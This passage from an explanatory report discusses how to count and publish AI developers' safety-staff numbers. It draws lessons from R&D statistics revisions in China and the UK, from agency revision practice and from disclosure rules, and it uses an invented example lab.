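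Some users made the opposite mistake and compared the old Chinese figures with other countries' as if the definitions matched. UNESCO's 2010 science report used China's 2007 count of 1.42 million, by which China, the United States and the European Union each had about a fifth of the world's researchers. It predicted that China would soon overtake the United States. But China had already changed its definition, and its 2009 count was 19 percent below the 2007 figure. According to CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*, UNESCO's next report said that China had been ahead since 2011, "as predicted". The prediction came true, but under a different definition from the one it was based on. Under the old definition, China would probably have moved ahead by 2008 or 2009.

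The OECD treated a later problem with Chinese data more strictly. An OECD information note (2023) explained why it had withheld several headline R&D figures for 2019 to 2021. The reported number of university researchers had jumped by 42 percent in 2019 without an adequate explanation. For 2020, China had reported more researchers in manufacturing (1.377 million) than in the whole business sector (1.334 million), which includes manufacturing. The OECD left a gap while it waited for answers, after which it could confirm the data, flag a break or ask for corrections. CEIC's copy now has figures through 2022, so the gap was temporary.

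A similar check on a safety count takes almost no effort. If the teams listed under a department add up to more people than the department has, the compiler has either counted someone twice or mixed two dates, and should find out which before calculating any growth rate.

### British business R&D in 2022

In September 2022, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) raised its estimate of business R&D in 2020 from £26.9 billion to £43.0 billion. The old estimate came from a survey of companies already known to do R&D. ONS identified them mostly through other business surveys, which covered every large company but only a sample of small ones. Many small companies therefore had no chance of being identified. The method had hardly changed since the 1980s, when large companies did most of the research.

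The problem had already shown up in a comparison with a second source. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, publishes the R&D spending for which companies claim tax relief, and its latest total was £11.2 billion higher than the estimate from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). When the ONS (2022) compared the records, it found that companies in both sources reported similar amounts in each. The main difference was that many small companies appeared only in the tax data.

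ONS couldn't go back and survey the missing companies, so it adjusted the totals for 2018, the last year before the pandemic for which it trusted the figures. Another survey covered a wider range of businesses and recorded whether they did R&D, but not how much. ONS compared the number of R&D performers in the two surveys for each size of company and type of product, and scaled up the spending accordingly. It then applied its published growth rates to the adjusted 2018 figures to get new estimates for 2019 and 2020.

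That last step is a ratio splice, run forward from 2018 instead of backward. The new figure for each year is 1.6 times the old one, so the revision grows with the series, from £15.0 billion in 2018 to £15.6 billion in 2019 and £16.1 billion in 2020.

A constant ratio assumes that the survey missed the same fraction of R&D every year. This fits poorly with ONS's explanation that small companies were doing a growing share of the research. Spending claimed under the tax scheme for smaller companies rose by 140 percent in five years. Some of that increase may only mean that more companies learned to claim, but if the missing fraction was growing, the spliced series understates growth. ONS acknowledged that it had designed the adjustment to correct levels, not growth rates, and called it an interim solution. ONS later reported that it had redesigned the survey for 2022 and raised the sample from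 5,400 to about 38,500 businesses.

ONS published the revised figures only for 2018 onward, which leaves a break between 2017 and 2018. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *The UK is doing more R&D than was previously thought* (2022) warned that this ruled out longer comparisons. Putting the old figure for 2017 next to the new one for 2018 makes business R&D appear to jump by more than half in a year, which did not happen.

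The revised figures suggested that the country had already met the government's target of spending 2.4 percent of GDP on R&D. Research Professional News' *Office for National Statistics review finds £15 billion more spent on R&D* pointed out that the government might soon claim progress "without doing much else". Josh Martin, a Bank of England adviser quoted by Science|Business, thought the result showed only that "the target was wrong". This seems right, since a target set with one measure means little when progress is checked with another. A company that promised to have a fifth of its staff working on safety could likewise keep its promise by changing how it counts them.

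The other argument was about R&D tax relief. The gap between the two sources had first drawn public attention to possible fraud in claims for the relief, according to Science|Business' *Controversy intensifies over UK R&D tax relief*. In November 2022 the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, cut the relief for small companies, citing fraudulent claims. Business groups replied that the new figures showed small companies spent more on R&D than ONS had thought. The revised estimate for 2020 was higher than the tax figure, so the original gap was poor evidence of fraud, though the revision doesn't prove the claims were honest.

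### Three growth rates for Lab A

Lab A's change between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 now has three values, all calculated correctly from the same invented facts:

| Basis | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team name | 30 | 65 | +117% | How many people are in teams with "safety" or "alignment" in the name? |
| 2024 team structure | 57.3 | 65 | +13% | How much did the group that is now Safety Systems grow? |
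| Work done | 55 | 42 | −24% | How many people work mainly on preventing serious harm from AI? |

The 117 percent increase is nearly useless as a measure of effort, because it compares a team of alignment researchers with a team made up mostly of enforcement staff. It describes a change in Lab A's organization chart, which would interest someone studying how the company presents itself.

A manager who wants to know whether a department is growing can reasonably use the 13 percent figure. It compares like with like, as far as the crosswalk allows, but most people in that department don't do safety work by the definition. The figure also barely reflects the change in Alignment. The number of people from that team doing safety work at Lab A fell from 30 to 16, but on the 2024 team basis the team's contribution falls only from 5.5 to 4, because most of its members would not have been in Safety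 Systems.

The 24 percent fall comes from applying one written definition to named people in both years, so it is the figure to quote on whether Lab A has more people working on safety than it had a year ago. The figure depends on that definition, and anyone who prefers a different one would need to recount both years with it instead of adjusting the percentage. The comparison can't yet be extended to 2021 and 2022 because nobody has classified the people who worked there then.

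## Stating the error and publishing revisions

Calculating the 24 percent fall at Lab A, the invented developer, requires knowing what everyone was working on at the end of 2024. A real compiler would rarely know that much. Suppose the compiler can see the work of only 9 of the 18 people in Post-training, and 6 of those 9 do safety work.

### Bounds for people whose work is unknown

The compiler can count the 9 unknown people first as all out of scope and then as all in scope. Elsewhere at Lab A, 30 people meet the definition, so the 2024 count is between 30 + 6 = 36 and 30 + 6 + 9 = 45. The 2023 count was 55, so the count fell by between 18 and 35 percent. The compiler can report that the number of people doing safety work fell, but not exactly how much. The count could have held steady only if the compiler missed at least 10 more people.

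The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error is unsuitable here because it assumes that chance decided whose work was visible. If the 9 visible people are treated as a sample, two thirds of them do safety work, which implies 12 of the 18 and a total of 42. The formula adds about 4 people either way, for a range of 38 to 46. But 46 is impossible, since counting all of the other 9 as safety staff gives only 45. The bottom of the range is too high, because people who move to product work may stop publishing, so the other 9 could well include fewer safety staff than the visible 9. If they include none, the true count is 36.

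A sampling margin can mislead even more when the compiler traces everyone. The margin is then zero because there is no sample, but the count still depends on the definition and on how the coder applied it.

Bounds also leave out people who never made it onto the roster. Census offices estimate how many people they missed by comparing the census with a separate survey, and the same method works with two lists of safety staff. If one source finds $n_1$ people, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ people are on both lists, the estimated total is

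$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose author lists give 24 people, profiles give 30, and 18 people appear in both. Together the lists contain 36 different people, and the formula gives a total of 40 (24 × 30 ÷ 18), so about 4 people are probably missing from both. This assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make someone more likely to appear on the other. In practice, people who publish are probably also more likely to keep a public profile, which would make the number missed higher than 4.

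### Coders, disputes and choices

Coders who disagree are another source of error. The earlier example had two people agreeing on how to classify 81 of Lab A's original 90 staff. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of people on whom the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each coder assigned the same number of each label at random. Suppose that in 5 of the 9 disagreements only the first coder counts the person as in scope, and in the other 4 only the second does, so their totals are 55 and 54. Then $p_e$ is 0.52 and kappa is 0.79, which most researchers would consider good.

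Kappa doesn't show whether the disagreements cancel out. If all 9 went the same way, the second coder would find only 46 people in scope, but kappa would be 0.80, almost the same as before. The compiler should therefore publish both coders' totals as well as kappa.

For a disputed event, such as the reported closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, the error is the difference between the counts under the two accounts. If the team's size isn't public, the compiler should state a low and a high guess at it.

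Definitions call for the same treatment. At Lab A, the three boundaries give very different levels for 2023, but it is possible to check whether they agree on the direction of change:

| Boundary (invented figures) | 2023 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: alignment research only | 30 | at most 22 | at least 27% |
| Primary purpose: serious harm | 55 | 42 | 24% |
| Broad: any harm from AI, however minor | 90 | at most 89 | at least 1% |

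The 22 are the 16 former Alignment members who still do safety work and the 6 new hires in scope. The 89 are the members of the three old teams who stayed at the company, plus all 11 new hires. The count therefore falls whichever boundary is used, though under the broad one it might fall by only one person.

The choice of splice matters most for the earliest years. For 2021, the two splices and the rough correction give counts for Lab A ranging from 9 to 39 under the 2024 team structure. Because this range is so wide, the compiler should publish all three values or none.

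The compiler should give the bounds for missing people next to the main figure and show the alternative definitions and splices as separate series, rather than combine all these errors into one margin. The statistical formulas for combining errors rely on random errors partly canceling when added. No probability can be attached to the choice of boundary, because it isn't random and someone who wants the narrow count is asking a different question.

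### How statistical agencies publish revisions

Some errors shrink over time as people update their profiles and papers come out. Statistical agencies similarly publish early figures that they expect to revise. European statistical offices distinguish between routine revisions that add late data, major revisions that adopt a new definition or method, and unscheduled corrections of mistakes. Readers can then find out which of these changed the figure for a past year.

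Agencies also announce the schedule of revisions in advance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each monthly estimate of jobs twice, as late replies arrive, and once a year adjusts its estimates to a nearly complete count from employers' tax records. In August 2024 the bureau announced that the annual adjustment would probably lower the figure for March 2024 by 818,000 jobs. The final reduction was 598,000, or about 0.4 percent.

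An announced revision schedule makes it harder to accuse an agency of changing figures for political reasons, but it doesn't prevent the accusation. In August 2025, after a regular monthly report cut the job estimates for May and June by 258,000, President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and claimed that its figures were rigged. A compiler who revises a company's safety count downward could face similar accusations. An announced schedule would at least show that the timing wasn't chosen to hurt the company.

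When the definition or method changes, agencies try to run the old and new series side by side. Before redesigning its household survey in 1994, the bureau tested the new questionnaire for 18 months on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month. Unemployment was about half a percentage point higher in the test than in the official survey, but later research attributed most of that gap to the test sample and hardly any to the new questions. Classifying the same people both ways avoids differences between samples.

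Keeping every vintage, or dated edition, of a series is good practice. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps a collection of US economic data as it stood in each quarter since 1965, so researchers can see what people knew at the time.

Published figures for Anthropic's total staff show the problem with overwriting. The Information updates its page on the company's leadership in place. *Anthropic* (Pasricha, 2025), last updated on November 12, 2025, put the company's staff at more than 2,000. Palazzolo's version (2026), last updated on May 18, 2026, puts it at around 3,000. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own figure for September 30 was about 5,300.

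If all three figures were right on their dates, Anthropic added at most about 160 people a month until May and then about 500 a month. Hiring may have tripled, or the May update may have changed other parts of the page and left an old staff total in place. The date of an update doesn't show when someone last checked each number, so a compiler should save a copy of the page and record a separate date for each figure.

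Share prospectuses handle revisions better. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a filing date of October 26 and a notice on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change. A week later the company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a separate document, and the original is still available for comparison.

An official figure can also show how far off earlier outside counts were. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, and The Information's page lists roughly 300 a year earlier. If growth was fairly steady between those dates, Anthropic had between 530 and 670 employees in July 2024. LinkedIn's count of 839 for that month was therefore probably too high, and People Data Labs' count of 483 was probably too low.

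### A template for a safety-staff series

Each edition of a safety count should carry enough information for a stranger to repeat it. For Lab A, the first edition might look like this:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Edition | first, March 2025 |
| Date of count | December 31, 2024 |
| Definition | version 1: work mainly to prevent serious harm from AI |
| Headcount | 36 to 45 |
| FTE | not estimated |
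| Same definition, 2023 | 55 |
| Break flag | none here; "b" in the team-name series |
| People whose work is unknown | 9, all in Post-training |
| Coder agreement, 2023 | 81 of 90; kappa 0.79; totals 55 and 54 |
| Disputed events | none |
| Next edition | September 2025 |

Suppose that by September, new papers and updated profiles show what the other 9 people in Post-training were doing in December, and 6 of them were in scope. The second edition then gives 42 for 2024. The compiler should publish the new count as a routine revision, explain the change in one line, and leave the first edition online. Otherwise, someone who wrote down "36 to 45" in the spring and "42" in the fall might think Lab A had hired or lost people.

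The revision policy can be short. It should state the months when new editions appear, how far back each edition may change the series, and how large a mistake must be to justify a correction before the next edition. When the written definition changes, it should get a new version number, and at least one year should be counted under both versions.

After a few editions, past revisions help show how large the error in the newest figure might be. Suppose the first estimates for three years were 4 too low, 3 too high and 5 too low. The average size of the revisions, ignoring direction, is 4, which suggests how far to trust the newest figure. The average with direction included is +2, which suggests a persistent undercount, like the one a reader suspected in McAleese's estimates of the whole field, though three revisions are too few to be confident of it.

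### What a developer could release

A developer could remove most of this guesswork by counting its safety staff once at each reorganization and reporting the count under both the old and the new structure. It would need to publish the date, the definition of safety staff, the headcount and FTE for each team, and the number of people who moved from each old team to each new one.

Both totals describe the same people on the same day, so they should match. If they don't, either someone made a mistake or the definition changed along with the teams. At Lab A, such a release would have shown that most of Safety Systems came from Usage Enforcement. Outsiders wouldn't have needed to trace 90 people or guess where the 12 who left would have ended up.

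The work is modest, since the personnel department already knows who moved where. Someone still has to decide whose work meets the definition, but team leaders know this far better than outsiders. Companies may reasonably worry about helping rivals recruit their staff or exposing individuals. They could combine groups of fewer than five people and publish a few months late, and the figures would be almost as useful.

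Outsiders would still have to trust the company on borderline cases, but they could dispute a written definition more easily than a number with no definition.

### What current rules require

None of the main disclosure rules requires a safety headcount.

In 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules to require public companies to describe their "human capital resources". The description must include the number of employees and any staffing measures that management focuses on in running the business, but only where these are material to understanding the company. The SEC did not define "human capital" and rejected requests for standard figures, such as separate counts of full-time, part-time and contract staff, so a company can comply by reporting a single total. Even that total may be of little use for a developer inside a larger group. Alphabet's total, for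 example, covers the whole group and doesn't show the size of Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is an important case because the company presents safety as part of its purpose. EconoTimes reports a total of about 5,300 staff. Both EconoTimes and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, use total staff to show that revenue per employee had reached $6.6 million, but neither breaks the total down by function. If the filing does divide staff by function, the figures would normally be in its description of the business, and later amendments could add or change them. For now, anyone calculating the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety can use the total as the denominator but has to get the number of safety staff elsewhere.

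Anthropic could also include a count of safety staff in its reports to shareholders. The prospectus describes it as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which means that it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years. The board chooses the standards for measuring that progress and could include the number of people doing safety work, although the law doesn't require Anthropic to make the report public.

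The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models should define who is responsible for managing severe risks and give those people adequate resources, including staff. Developers describe their arrangements to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code sets no number for adequate staffing, so a developer could halve its safety staff and still argue that it complied. The code is also voluntary, although following it is one way to show compliance with binding parts of the EU's AI Act.

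California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal governance, but developers don't have to report how many people carry it out. One provision resembles a revision policy, requiring developers that materially change their framework to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. If the framework names the teams responsible for each task, a reorganization might trigger this requirement and give outsiders a dated entry for the event log.

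SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An inflated safety headcount could arguably break this rule, but a company that defines safety staff vaguely could easily defend its count.

### Whether publishing counts would encourage relabeling

Publishing a safety headcount would give companies a reason to inflate it, and the easiest way is to relabel existing staff. Companies have done this with R&D spending. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu, 2021) studied a large tax cut for companies whose R&D spending passed a set share of their sales. Many companies reported spending just above the threshold, and their recorded administrative expenses dropped at the same point. The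 paper estimated that relabeled expenses made up about a quarter of reported R&D. The tax cut also increased real research.

A company preparing to sell shares has an extra reason to relabel existing employees as safety staff instead of hiring more people. Hiring 100 more people would lower Anthropic's revenue per employee by about 2 percent, while moving 100 existing employees into the safety category would not change it.

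Companies already have an incentive to inflate their safety headcounts, since commentators such as Olson judge them by rough estimates of their safety staff. If the count is based on the work people do and the definition is fixed, a company could inflate it only by misdescribing that work. Someone outside the companies should set the definition, because if each developer writes its own, the one with the broadest definition will look the most responsible.

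The Chinese study also suggests that compilers can catch relabeling by looking for a category that shrinks as the safety category grows. If a company reports 40 more safety staff in a year when it hired almost nobody and its product quality team lost 40 people, the compiler should ask what those 40 now do differently.

An outside check can be small. Suppose a company reports 200 safety staff, of whom 40 don't meet the definition. An auditor who interviews 20 of them at random has only about a 1 percent chance of missing all 40. The company would have to hand over a full list and let people speak freely, which few companies would do for a stranger. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, even if its rivals don't. These evaluators would be well placed to check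 a sample of names if their agreement with the company allowed it.

A company could hire people to do real safety work and then ignore them, and neither a definition nor an audit would reveal this. A count is therefore more informative alongside evidence of what the staff did, such as the evaluations they completed and the releases the company delayed or changed as a result. This evidence needs definitions too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Without a rule for which projects counted, outsiders couldn't have verified the promise even with complete records of who used the computers.

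Companies may also want to make their safety work look smaller. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds more like a normal company to investors. A developer with the same aim could list safety engineers as product staff, which would make its published count too low. An auditor who interviews only the people on the safety list would miss them, so the sample should also include some employees the company classified as doing other work.
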